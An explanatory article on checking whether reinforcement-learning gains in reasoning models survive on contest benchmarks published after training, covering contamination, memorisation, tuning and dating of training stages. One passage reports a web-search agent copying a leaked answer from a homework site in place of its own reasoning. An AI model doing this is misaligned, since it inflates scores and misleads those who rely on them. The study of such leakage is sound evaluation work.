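# Testing whether reinforcement-learning gains generalise with benchmarks published after training

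## Why researchers test reasoning models on problems published later

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they give an answer. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and scores on mathematics and programming tests have climbed steeply since this training began. But most of those tests were on the public web, where developers collect training text, before the training ended. A higher score may therefore mean that a model reasons better, or that it had already seen the questions. To tell these apart, researchers test the model on problems first published after its training ended. Mathematics and programming contests are good sources because they publish new problems with definite answers on known dates.

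### What the training rewards and what a score measures

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) may follow, which trains the model to imitate written solutions, often from a stronger model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no solution to imitate. The model writes several answers to a question, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and an update makes the successful answers more likely. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version, in which the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

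Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm, rates the answers to a question against one another. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way, as DeepSeek-AI (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, with 16 sampled answers per question. For an answer *i* with reward r_i, the algorithm computes an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

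Suppose four of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, within limits on how far one step may move the model. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal. A right answer earns the same reward whether the model remembered it or worked it out.

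A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. One popular benchmark is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a yearly US school contest. According to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, each year's AIME has two exams of 15 problems, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, which a program can grade by exact match. Researchers usually report pass@1, the average chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and estimate it by running the model through the test many times.

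The gain from reinforcement learning is the model's score after training minus the starting model's score on the same test with the same settings. R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a gain of 62.3 points. The settings affect the measured gain. Wu and colleagues found that some models in the Qwen2.5 family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored far lower when the question was wrapped in the official chat template, so part of an apparent gain was only the model adapting to the template.

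AIME 2024 was held in early 2024, and DeepSeek released V3, the model family it used to build R1-Zero, that December. AIME 2024 is therefore an earlier benchmark for R1-Zero, meaning a test that was public before some stage of the model's training ended. The 62-point gain may come mostly from skill, but the figure alone doesn't show how much came from memory.

### How memory can pass for skill

Contamination is the presence of test problems, answers or close copies of them in any data that developers use to train or select a model. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, distinguish this exposure during training from memorisation, which means that someone can extract exact or nearly exact copies of training data from the finished model. A model trained on a problem once among trillions of tokens may retain nothing useful from it.

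Wu and colleagues measured how much of MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised. They gave this specialised mathematics model the first 60% of each problem's text and let it continue. It reproduced the remaining 40% word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, were 3.8% and 2.4%. They also gave a related model, Qwen2.5-7B, only the opening words of one question about positive integers. It produced the rest of the question, about perfect powers and the number 2^24, and then solved it correctly.

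Mathematical ability does not let a model predict the rest of an unfinished question. On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, released after the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's exact completion rate fell to 0.0% and its rate of correct answers to 2.0%, about the same as Llama's. Models can guess a few endings, presumably because contest questions often close with stock phrases. Given 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the AIME 2025 problems exactly and Llama3.1-8B completed 10.0%. Given 60%, neither model completed any exactly.

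Memorised answers can inflate the gain from reinforcement learning as well as the starting score. A model can remember an answer but produce it only some of the time. Reinforcement learning can then make the model produce that answer more reliably, which raises the score even though the model has learned no new mathematics. Wu and colleagues argue that this happened to Qwen2.5 when they trained it with faulty rewards.

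### Why setting problems aside is not enough

The usual safeguard in machine learning is a held-out split, in which a researcher trains a model on one part of a collection of problems and tests it on the other. This works when the researcher controls everything the model learns from, which is seldom the case in research on RLVR. A university group typically downloads a model that a company has already pre-trained, then runs its own reinforcement learning on it. The group can keep the test problems out of its own training set, but it cannot remove them from the pre-training data, and it usually cannot check whether they are there because few companies publish those data.

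A test posted on the web may already be in a model's training data, whatever its makers intended. Roberts and colleagues note that parts of BIG-Bench, a large public benchmark, ended up in the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4, even though its makers had put a marker string in every file so that developers could find and exclude it. Developers who search their own data for matching runs of words will also miss rephrased problems, as Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) of Microsoft acknowledged in *Phi-4 Technical Report*.

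Some benchmarks instead keep their problems private. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), whose *MathArena* tests models on new mathematics contests, object that outsiders cannot verify scores on a private test, that its owners may give some companies access and refuse others, and that it is expensive. One such test needed a prize pool of $500,000 to attract questions. Testers pay nothing to have contest problems written, and anyone can repeat the test once the contest is over.

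### The inference and its assumptions

A later benchmark is a test whose problems were first published after every stage of the model's training had ended. The argument from such a test to a conclusion about reinforcement learning has four steps, and the first three depend on facts the tester has to establish.

1. The problems were not public while the model was training. This assumes that the tester knows the true date of the newest training material, at every stage, and that the problems really were new on the day of the contest. Contest organisers do vet their problems for originality, which helps.
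2. The model therefore cannot have memorised their answers. This assumes that no older problem was so close that its answer would serve, and that the model cannot look the answers up during the test.
3. The gain persists on these problems. This assumes that the starting model and the trained model sat the later test under the same settings, and that the difference between them is larger than chance would produce. On a contest of 30 problems each one is worth 3.3 points. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, found that two averages of five runs by the same model could differ by 5 to 10 points on AIME 2025.
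4. The gain is therefore not mere recall of those items. This follows if the other steps hold, and it is a narrow conclusion. It leaves open whether there is any transfer, meaning improvement on problems that differ in kind from those in training.

Researchers differ in how far they trust dates to show that a model has not already seen a problem. *USA* uses AIME 2025 and the February 2026 edition of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), another school contest, and says they reduce the risk of contamination for models whose training data are older. *ScienceArena* (2026), which tests models on science olympiads, is stricter. After comparing release dates with exam dates, it accepts only the case of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose stable version came out on 17 June 2025, before that July's international chemistry and physics olympiads. The model scored 36.71 out of 60 on the chemistry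 theory paper and 24.1 out of 30 on the physics one, just above the gold-medal marks. Even in this case, the researchers do not treat the release date as proof that the model had never seen the material.

That caution makes most sense for models that a company runs on its own servers, where an outsider cannot see which version is running. Model weights that a tester downloaded before the contest cannot have changed since, so for those models the first step is about as secure as it can be.

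### Memory, tuning and skill

A familiar test can overstate a model's ability even when none of the test problems were in the training data. During development, a team trains many versions with different data and settings, and keeps the one that scores best on some benchmark. This selection inflates the score, because even if 20 versions are equally good, one will score highest by luck, and the team will publish that one. Balunovic and colleagues count such tuning and selection as contamination, in the wide sense given above.

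Developers can keep tuning from affecting a model's score by testing it on an exam they didn't use during development. OpenAI did this when it tested GPT-4 on school and professional exams. According to *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company obtained most of its multiple-choice exams in pairs, adjusted its method on one exam in each pair, and generally ran the other once for the final score. But these were past papers and published practice exams, so GPT-4 could still have memorised questions from its training data. To check for this, OpenAI had to compare the questions with that data, which only the developer could do.

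A later benchmark guards against both memorisation and tuning, because developers can neither train on a contest that has not happened nor use its results to choose a version of the model. Once the contest is over, a team that compares several candidates on it loses the protection against tuning, even if the training data are older. If both memorisation and tuning are excluded, the remaining explanation for a good score is skill, in the limited sense of being able to solve new problems of the kind used in the contest.

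### Earlier uses of the idea

The comparison between older and newer problems began in programming, with a simpler question than whether reinforcement-learning gains generalise. In March 2023 Horace He noted that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest pre-2021 problems on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, but none of ten recent ones. Roberts and colleagues followed up with several thousand Codeforces problems. They used GPT-4's training cutoff, the date of its newest training material, as a natural experiment, and tested whether the model did better on problems that appeared more often on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. For problems from before the September 2021 cutoff, each unit increase on a logarithmic scale of GitHub mentions was associated with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test case. The association disappeared for problems from after the cutoff.

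Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, compared GPT-4's performance on Codeforces problems from before and after its training cutoff. It solved 81.42% of easy problems from before the cutoff and 11.73% of those from after it. On problems of medium difficulty, its solve rate fell from 43.72% to zero. These figures are for 2023 models and don't show what current models can do.

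A drop of this kind could also occur because the later problems were harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes such a drift in difficulty in a popular set of contest problems, and corrects for it using models whose training data extend past the whole period the problems cover. Huang and colleagues partly controlled for difficulty by grouping problems by a rating that Codeforces derives from contestants' results. Difficulty is a less likely explanation for the GitHub result, because Roberts and colleagues included each problem's difficulty in their analysis. They acknowledged that some unmeasured factor might have affected the result, and noted that GPT-4 had been trained on a small amount of material from after its stated cutoff.

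Developers soon used the method on their own models. For *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024), the company collected the latest contest problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, to avoid any that were in its pre-training data. Its model scored higher on the July and August contests, and the company acknowledged that it could not rule out contamination. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) then built *LiveCodeBench*, an ongoing benchmark that tags every problem with its contest date so that testers can select only those published after a model's cutoff. The first 511 problems dated from May 2023 to May 2024. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model fell from about 60% on the LeetCode problems of May 2023 to about zero on those of September. Its scores on problems from another site, AtCoder, stayed fairly level over the same months. A general lack of skill would probably have affected scores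 on both sites, so contamination from LeetCode is the likelier cause.

In December 2024, Microsoft applied the check to mathematics with phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues tested it on the November 2024 AMC 10 and AMC 12, the US contests that lead to the AIME. The four contests contained 78 distinct questions, all released on or after 6 November, when the data for every stage of phi-4's training were already complete. The team ran the test only after choosing its training settings. phi-4 outscored much larger models, and Abdin and colleagues concluded that its strong results on older mathematics tests did not come from contamination or overfitting.

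The phi-4 team disclosed in a footnote that it scored three final candidates on the contests. It chose one on other grounds, after it had seen the scores of the two it rejected, which shows how hard it is to keep a test entirely separate from development. All three averaged above 89 out of 150, so the choice can have made little difference. The result also measures how well the final model performed, not how much training improved it. It does not concern RLVR either, because phi-4's later training consisted of SFT and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

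Microsoft published the missing comparison in April 2025, for the model's successor. It had made Phi-4-reasoning from phi-4 by SFT, and then trained it with 90 steps of GRPO on about 6,000 mathematics problems. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues chose the version to release by its score on AIME 2024, which rose from 74.6% to 81.3%, so that 6.7-point gain may partly reflect tuning to the test. AIME 2025 appeared only after the training data were final, and the score on it rose by 14.9 points, from 63.1% to 78.0%, over 50 runs of each model. The starting model had more room to improve on AIME 2025, but the training also removed a larger share of its errors there, about 40% against 26%. The exact size of the gain deserves little weight because the contest has only 30 problems. However, memorised answers or the choice made on AIME 2024 cannot easily explain why the AIME 2025 score rose at all.

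## Which dates must be checked, and in what order

A model's training has no single end date. Microsoft knew that AIME 2025 was new to Phi-4-reasoning because it had set the data cutoff for every training stage itself. Outsiders have to reconstruct the timeline from release notes, dataset pages and papers. The strict standard requires that all training ended before the contest was held. A weaker standard allows training to continue after the contest, provided all the training data predates it. This still rules out memorised answers, but not tuning to the contest.

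A model trained with reinforcement learning has been through every training stage of its starting model, plus some of its own. A benchmark that tests the gain must therefore have been published after all of these stages. A common shortcut is to check only the starting model's dates, which can miss the stage being studied.

### From the web crawl to the day of the test

Pre-training uses more text than any other stage of training, and individual pages are selected least carefully. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with 688 billion parameters, pre-trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens. Web text made up about 70% of the mixture at the start. If a contest takes place before the web crawl for such a model ends, its problems can enter the data along with forum threads and worked solutions, in any number of copies, even if nobody at the company selected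 them.

Developers then shift the mixture towards text they consider higher quality. For A.X K2, the share of web text fell to 26% in the second stage and 12% in the third. Instruction-style data, written in the same format as SFT data, rose from 3% in the first stage to 22% in the second. In the second stage, SK Telecom began selecting documents for difficulty as well as educational value, and a contest problem with a full solution would presumably score well on both. A leaked problem also makes up a larger share of this smaller mixture than of the crawl. Developers may assemble curated material months after the crawl, so the crawl's cutoff date may not apply to it.

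For SFT data, developers need to check both when the problems appeared and when the model that wrote the solutions finished training. In *SOD*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) began training small models to use tools with about 3,000 solutions that a larger model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, had written using a code interpreter. The problems came from existing collections, including LeetCode, which limits the risk of contamination but does not remove it. A teacher that is newer than the benchmark may have memorised it, and can supply a remembered answer when it meets a close copy of a test problem. If developers ask the teacher to invent practice problems, it can also reproduce test questions. Zhong and colleagues later used a second teacher, a Qwen3-4B model, to guide the students token by token through their own attempts, so the dates of that model's training data need checking too.

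Test questions that leak into the reinforcement-learning problems distort a measured gain most directly, because the trained model has practised them and the starting model has not. All of the resulting inflation counts as gain, whereas a leak in pre-training also raises the starting model's score.

If the benchmark is already public when developers choose which saved version of the model (the final checkpoint) to publish, they can tune that choice to the benchmark, even though choosing a checkpoint adds no text to the training data.

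The weights of a downloadable model are fixed at release. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that most companies that run models on their own servers also leave the weights of a named version unchanged, but may update the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. New information can reach the model that way. A model with a search tool could also look up the answers on the day of the test, so the MathArena team gives models a local computing environment with no internet access (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, *Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026).

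### Working backwards from the release date

These dates are easiest to check in reverse order, starting with the release of the trained model's weights. Release comes after every training stage, so a contest held after it meets the strict standard, even if the developer has published nothing about its data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* likewise treats the release date as a firm upper limit on the cutoff, apart from changes to system prompts.

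Academic papers on RLVR often fail this first check, because the group trains a model, tests it and publishes within a few months, and the contest falls somewhere in that period. The tester can then check the company's work and the group's work separately. The release date of the starting model covers everything the company did. For what the group added, the tester needs the publication dates of the SFT and reinforcement-learning problems, and the release date of any teacher model. If all these dates precede the contest, the weaker standard holds. The tester still needs to find out whether the group looked at the contest during development, and how it ran the final test.

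A stated training cutoff is useful mainly when a contest falls between the end of a model's training data and its release, because the release date cannot show whether the model could have trained on the contest's problems. However, stated cutoffs are less dependable than release dates.

### Why a stated cutoff can mislead

Companies publish cutoffs to tell users how current a model's knowledge is, not to help researchers separate training data from test data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that the real cutoff can fall up to a few months after the stated one, so a contest held soon after the stated cutoff may already be in the training data.

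Anthropic publishes separate dates for the limit of a model's reliable knowledge and the end of its training data. For Claude Haiku 4.5, these are February 2025 and July 2025. *FinCutBench* (2026), which measures how far models' financial knowledge extends, also found a boundary in February. Brown University held its mathematics olympiad, one of the contests on MathArena, in April 2025, between the two dates. Anyone who relied on the February date, stated or measured, would wrongly count that olympiad as new to the model.

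A model's knowledge may not extend to its reported training cutoff, because a model can train on text without learning it well enough to recall it. *Dated Data* (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date that a model's knowledge of a given source reflects. Researchers find this date by measuring the model's perplexity, or how badly it predicts text, on dated versions of the same material, such as Wikipedia articles. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest relative perplexity, as explained in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), which applies the method to five more models. For many models, the effective cutoff differed sharply from the date the developer had reported. *Dated Data* attributed this to the many near-duplicates that developers had failed to remove from the training data, and to the good deal of old text in recent releases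 of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

A model's estimated, declared and self-reported knowledge cutoffs can differ widely. *LLMLagBench* (2025) used time-sensitive factual questions to estimate a cutoff of September 2023 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. It gives the declared cutoff as July 2024. The model's own answer, when asked, was September 2021, so a model's account of its cutoff can't replace a record of its data.

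Such measurements can disprove a stated cutoff but not confirm it. If a model reliably knows about events after that date, the date is wrong. If its knowledge seems to end earlier, its training data may still include some text from the later months, and a few pages of contest solutions would hardly change an average over thousands of news facts or encyclopedia articles.

Many models have no stated cutoff date to test. *FinCutBench* found no explicit knowledge cutoff or overall data cutoff in the official sources for the four Qwen models it examined. For DeepSeek V4.1, it found a May 2025 date for some of the material and a crawl period of roughly 2024 to 2026. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3.2 as having no public cutoff. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of how well models check citations, had to infer a limit for one Mistral model from its release date and its predecessor's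 cutoff. These missing dates matter for RLVR because many academic groups start from Qwen models, for which the release date is often the only date available.

### The dates behind the Seirênes results

A paper from May 2026 illustrates how the checks work on a typical academic project. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*, trained three Qwen models with a form of RLVR in which one model plays two roles. As the Reasoner, it solves mathematics problems. As the Adversary, it writes plausible but misleading hints, which it then has to resist as the Reasoner. For each problem the model first writes eight answers without a hint. It then writes two hints, and eight more answers in response to each. The Adversary's reward for a hint is the drop in the success rate:

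reward = (share correct without the hint) − (share correct with the hint)

If the Reasoner solves a problem in six of eight attempts without the hint and two of eight with it, the hint's reward is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. GRPO trains the Reasoner on both sets of answers. The main tests contain no hints, so they measure ordinary problem solving.

Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on AIME 2026 rose from 5.3% to 17.8%, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's score on HMMT 2026 rose from 31.9% to 39.4%. They averaged scores over 32 answers per problem on both contests. Alibaba released the first model in September 2024 and the second in August 2025. Both contests took place in February 2026, so the problems cannot have been in either starting model's training data.

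The same is not true of every test in the paper. The table compares each test's date with the release dates of the two models and the age of the reinforcement-learning problems. Scores are percentages before and after training.

| Test | First public | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (September 2024) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 (August 2025) | Reinforcement-learning problems (early 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
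| AIME 2024 | February 2024 | Older than the model: 10.2 → 22.8 | Older than the model: 61.5 → 74.3 | May include some of the test |
| AIME 2025 | February 2025 | Newer than the model: 5.5 → 15.4 | Older than the model: 48.8 → 64.9 | Dates too close to exclude overlap |
| IMO-Bench | Collection: November 2025; problems may be older | Uncertain: 8.8 → 13.3 | Uncertain: 34.1 → 41.9 | Uncertain |
| AIME 2026 | February 2026 | Newer than the model: 5.3 → 17.8 | Newer than the model: 56.8 → 70.8 | About a year older than the test |
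| HMMT 2026 | February 2026 | Newer than the model: 2.7 → 8.5 | Newer than the model: 31.9 → 39.4 | About a year older than the test |

A benchmark's problems can be older than the benchmark itself. IMO-Bench appeared on 3 November 2025, after the release of all three starting models, but some of its olympiad-level problems may have been public for years. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat it as an additional test and do not claim that every problem in it is new.

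The release dates limit what Alibaba's training can have contained, but Zhang and colleagues did their own reinforcement learning later, and they do not date their training runs. In an extended run on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they tracked accuracy on AIME 2025 and AIME 2026 during training, so the 2026 contest was already public during at least that run. AIME 2026 is newer than the starting model but not clearly newer than the trained one, so the strict standard cannot be met.

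The weaker standard depends on the age of the problems in the new training. Zhang and colleagues drew these from two public sets, DAPO-Math-17K and OpenR1-Math. The papers and project pages they cite for the sets date from January and March 2025, at least about 11 months before the 2026 contests. If they used the sets as first published, neither can contain AIME 2026 or HMMT 2026. In the main runs, the model being trained wrote the hints and an answer checker determined the rewards, so no newer model supplied text. A side experiment used hints from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so the timeline for that run must also include that model's dates.

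AIME 2025 is weaker evidence against contamination than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They count it as a contamination check for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because the contest took place after the model's release. But the contest was held on 6 and 12 February 2025, and the DAPO paper followed in March, so only a direct search of the DAPO problem set, not its publication date, could show that it excludes AIME 2025. Their defence of AIME 2024 has a similar weakness. They concede that their training pool may overlap with that contest, but argue that the starting model's score of 10.2% shows little sign of memorised solutions. That score is evidence about Alibaba's training, but it is weak evidence about overlap in the later reinforcement learning, which would inflate the gain.

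Tuning is harder to rule out, though there are signs that it played only a small part. All three models in the main results followed the same nominal schedule of 200 steps, which leaves less room to pick a lucky checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues also kept two hints per problem to limit costs, although four gave a higher average score. But they could see the 2026 results while developing the method, and readers can't tell from the paper how much those results influenced them.

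On this evidence, memorised contest answers do not explain the gains on AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026. The size of the gains is less certain, because 12.5 points on the 30 problems of an AIME amounts to fewer than four more problems solved on average, and the published scores have no margins of error. The gains also depend on the method. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, had the same training budget but raised AIME 2026 scores by only 4.0 points on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 5.4 on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. On the largest of the three models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, DAPO gained 6.2 points on AIME 2025, which is older than the model, and 0.1 on AIME 2026, which is newer. Seirênes gained 13.5 and 4.6 points on the same two contests. Both methods gained more on the older contest, as one would expect if part of that gain came from familiarity, but with so few problems this is only suggestive.

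The paper also contains a comparison that may meet the strict standard. Where possible, Zhang and colleagues tested models that other groups had already released. One was trained with LUFFY, a method from an April 2025 paper that adds solutions from stronger models to the reinforcement learning. It scored 12.3% on AIME 2026, 7 points above the same Qwen2.5 starting model. If the LUFFY group published these weights in 2025, training ended before the contest, and nobody needs to check the training data.

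### Testing at once, or dating every problem

MathArena keeps the interval between contest and test as short as possible. Balunovic and colleagues ran models within hours or at most a few days of a contest's end, using each developer's recommended settings without tuning them. They acknowledge that a company could in theory update a hosted model in that interval, but argue that adding new data to a model takes much longer. The site also accepts later entries, because people want to see how newer models do on the same contest, and marks every model released after the contest with a warning sign.

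The warning is deliberately broad and marks a possible risk. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six months after AIME 2025, so its score of 95.0% on that contest falls under the warning. Yet *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* gives the model's reported knowledge cutoff as September 2024, five months before the contest. A reader who trusted that cutoff would accept the score as clean. Going by the release date is safer, because a knowledge cutoff may not cover the problems a company used in later reinforcement learning.

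More recently, Dekoninck and colleagues, the same team, compared models' scores on question sets from before and after the models' release and found them almost always very consistent. By then, MathArena had switched from contests to questions from new research papers, which it replaces monthly. The finding therefore supports the platform's current method but does not show that older AIME scores were free of contamination.

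LiveCodeBench instead dates its programming problems and lets the tester choose the window, so it can test models of different ages as long as it contains problems newer than the model. According to Zhong and colleagues, its sixth version holds 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. A window starting in October 2024 gives several months of problems published after the release of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but this version has no problems newer than Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which was released in August 2025.

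Testers sometimes choose a window because its problems are among the newest available, whether or not they are newer than the model. SK Telecom evaluated A.X K2 on problems from February to May 2025, citing the reduced risk of contamination. It published the results in August 2026, more than a year after the window closed, and had recently refreshed the model's web data. The model's score of 84.0% may well reflect skill, but the problems' dates offer no protection against contamination when the whole window precedes the model.

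### When AIME 2025 counts as recent

The word "recent" causes the same problem in mathematics. *USA* applies it to AIME 2025, but only for models with older training data. Zhong and colleagues apply it to both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with a similar condition. These conditions are correct, but both papers tested small models from the original Qwen3 family, which Alibaba released in late April 2025, more than two months after AIME 2025 and over a year after AIME 2024. Without a stated training cutoff, nobody outside the company can show that Qwen3 meets the condition for the 2025 contest, and it is very unlikely to meet it for the 2024 contest.

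The later training further weakens the case that AIME 2025 postdates training. Both groups did reinforcement learning on DAPO-Math, which was published a month after AIME 2025. Zhong and colleagues' SFT solutions came from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which Alibaba released in July 2025.

AIME 2025 does count as published after training for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as Alibaba released it. It also counts for a descendant of that model if all the added problems and teachers date from before February 2025. For the Qwen3 students in *USA*, the second mathematics test, HMMT February 2026, is better evidence because it is newer than both the Qwen3 release and the training problems. The paper's main results average the two contests into a single mathematics score, and the separate HMMT score appears only in the appendix.

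## How test material reaches a model despite the dates

Correct dates show that a contest's problems became public after a model's training ended, but an older page may have contained almost the same problem, or a teacher model that trained after the contest may have passed on what it learned. A company may also change a hosted model between two tests, and a model with a search tool can look up the answers. When the dates leave doubt, a researcher can look for traces of the test in the model itself, but reinforcement learning makes those traces harder to find.

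### Old problems in new contests

Contest organisers check their problems for originality, but they cannot check them against every forum post. Balunovic and colleagues used Deep Research, OpenAI's web-searching agent, to look for earlier versions of problems from AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. They list similar problems online for eight of the 30 AIME problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems. Six of the eight AIME matches were on Mathematics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who worked on Phi-4-reasoning, had already reported two of the eight.

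Some matches are closer than others. The first problem of AIME 2025 asks for the sum of the bases b above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. In base b these are b + 7 and 9b + 7, and a question on Quora asks for which b the first divides the second. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. That leaves b = 21 and b = 49, so the answer is 70. A model that remembered a good reply to the Quora question would only have to add the values of b above 9. Another problem asks when n + 2 divides 3(n + 3)(n² + 9), and its match is a forum question about n² + 27 with a different divisor. The same method solves both, but the numbers differ, so it would help a model to remember the method but not the answer.

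Balunovic and colleagues found that the matched problems were mostly easier ones and did not affect the overall results. This is convincing for the leading models, which solve easy AIME problems anyway, but less so for the small models common in RLVR research. Zhang and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 5.5% to 15.4% on AIME 2025, a gain of about three problems, and a weak model is likely to make its first gains on the easy ones. Their results give no evidence that near copies caused the gain, but the eight matched problems are more than enough to account for it. Rescoring the model before and after training without those eight would show whether they did.

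Near copies are also common in training data, where developers' filters miss most of them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", items that are worded differently from a test problem but would teach a model to solve it. They searched all the post-training data and 1% of the pre-training data, using software to pick out the closest candidates for each test problem and a language model to judge which were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of a set of Codeforces problems and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. No single published decontamination method they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the methods together removed 10.87% for Codeforces and 0.57% for MBPP.

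Some of these duplicates may derive from the benchmarks, but many were probably written independently. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers have done many times. If someone published that exercise as a new test tomorrow, last year's training data would already contain its solution. Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a duplicate, which fits the pattern on AIME 2025.

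Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how duplicates affect scores. They fine-tuned models on data that included duplicates of problems from MuSR, a reasoning test built on short stories, at the rate they had estimated for real training data (4 items in 10,000). Scores rose by 10 to 11 points even on MuSR problems whose duplicates they had left out. They did not test contest mathematics, where the effect may differ.

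Exact copies of test questions can also get into training data. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the model's developers had reported results. They have since corrected the error, which outsiders could find only because the data were public.

### What a teacher can pass on

If a teacher model writes out a remembered solution, a search of the SFT data might find it. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, studied a less visible route. They fine-tuned a teacher, Qwen3-1.7B, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, including those they later used in their test. The student models never trained on those questions. Some trained on the teacher's replies to Dolly, a public collection of general instructions, and others on number sequences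 the teacher generated.

The smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, rose from 26.26% to 31.31% on the GPQA test after training on the Dolly replies, and to 29.80% after training on the number sequences. As a control, the researchers repeated the training with a teacher that had not been fine-tuned on GPQA. Its Dolly replies left the student's score unchanged, and its number sequences raised the score to 28.28%. Compared with this control, the GPQA-trained teacher added about 5 points through the replies and 1.5 through the number sequences.

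These effects are small, amounting to ten and three more correct answers on a test of only 198 questions, and the student started close to the 25% expected from guessing. The result for number sequences could easily be chance. The one for Dolly replies is more persuasive because all four students in the study improved after training on them, although only Qwen3-0.6B had the control.

Mansurov and colleagues did not test a teacher newer than its student, and few real teachers will have been trained on a test as intensively as theirs. But if the effect is real, searching a student's training data for test questions is not enough to rule out contamination, since the student's data in their experiment contained none.

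### Changes to hosted models

Outsiders can detect some changes to a hosted model from its outputs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked 189 hosted models from ten providers every hour for more than four months. It recorded the probabilities each model gave for a single token, looked for shifts, and identified 37 suspected changes across seven providers. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to share details when asked about suspected changes, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

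This is good evidence that providers alter their services without notice, but weak evidence that new test problems reach models that way. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. A provider serving such a model is more likely to have changed its software, its settings or the compression of the weights than to have trained the model on problems from a recent contest. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety updates, lower costs and infrastructure as reasons for such changes.

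An update can distort a measured gain even if it adds no test material. If a provider changes its service after a tester scores the starting model but before they run the same test on the trained model, the change may account for some of the difference between the scores. Testers can avoid this by running downloaded weights themselves. For models they can't download, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a check that uses only the model's outputs and costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives.

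### Answers found during the test

A model that can search the web can find a benchmark's answers even if the benchmark was published after the model was trained. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of medical questions to Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches the web, and inspected its search results. Some results led only to pages about the benchmark. Others led to the text of the question or its source, and the most serious led to both the question and its answer.

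The agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older medical exam dataset. After finding a leaked answer, it was right more than 95% of the time. In one case it found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site, and used it instead of its own reasoning. Newer tests leaked much less. The agent retrieved the answers to three of 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many subjects.

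The researchers estimate that leakage of all kinds inflated scores by up to 4%. This assumes that questions with and without leakage are equally hard, which is doubtful. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 90.24% on questions with no sign of leakage but only 61.74% on those whose text it had found without the answer. Reading a question on a web page is very unlikely to have made it harder, so the two groups probably differed in difficulty from the start.

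Solutions to mathematics contests also appear online, so a model with a search tool could look up the answers to AIME 2026. If reinforcement learning had taught the model to search more effectively, it would find more of these answers than it did before training, and its higher score could be mistaken for a gain in mathematics. Dekoninck and colleagues block internet access because a search could turn up the papers their questions are based on.

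### Looking for traces in the model

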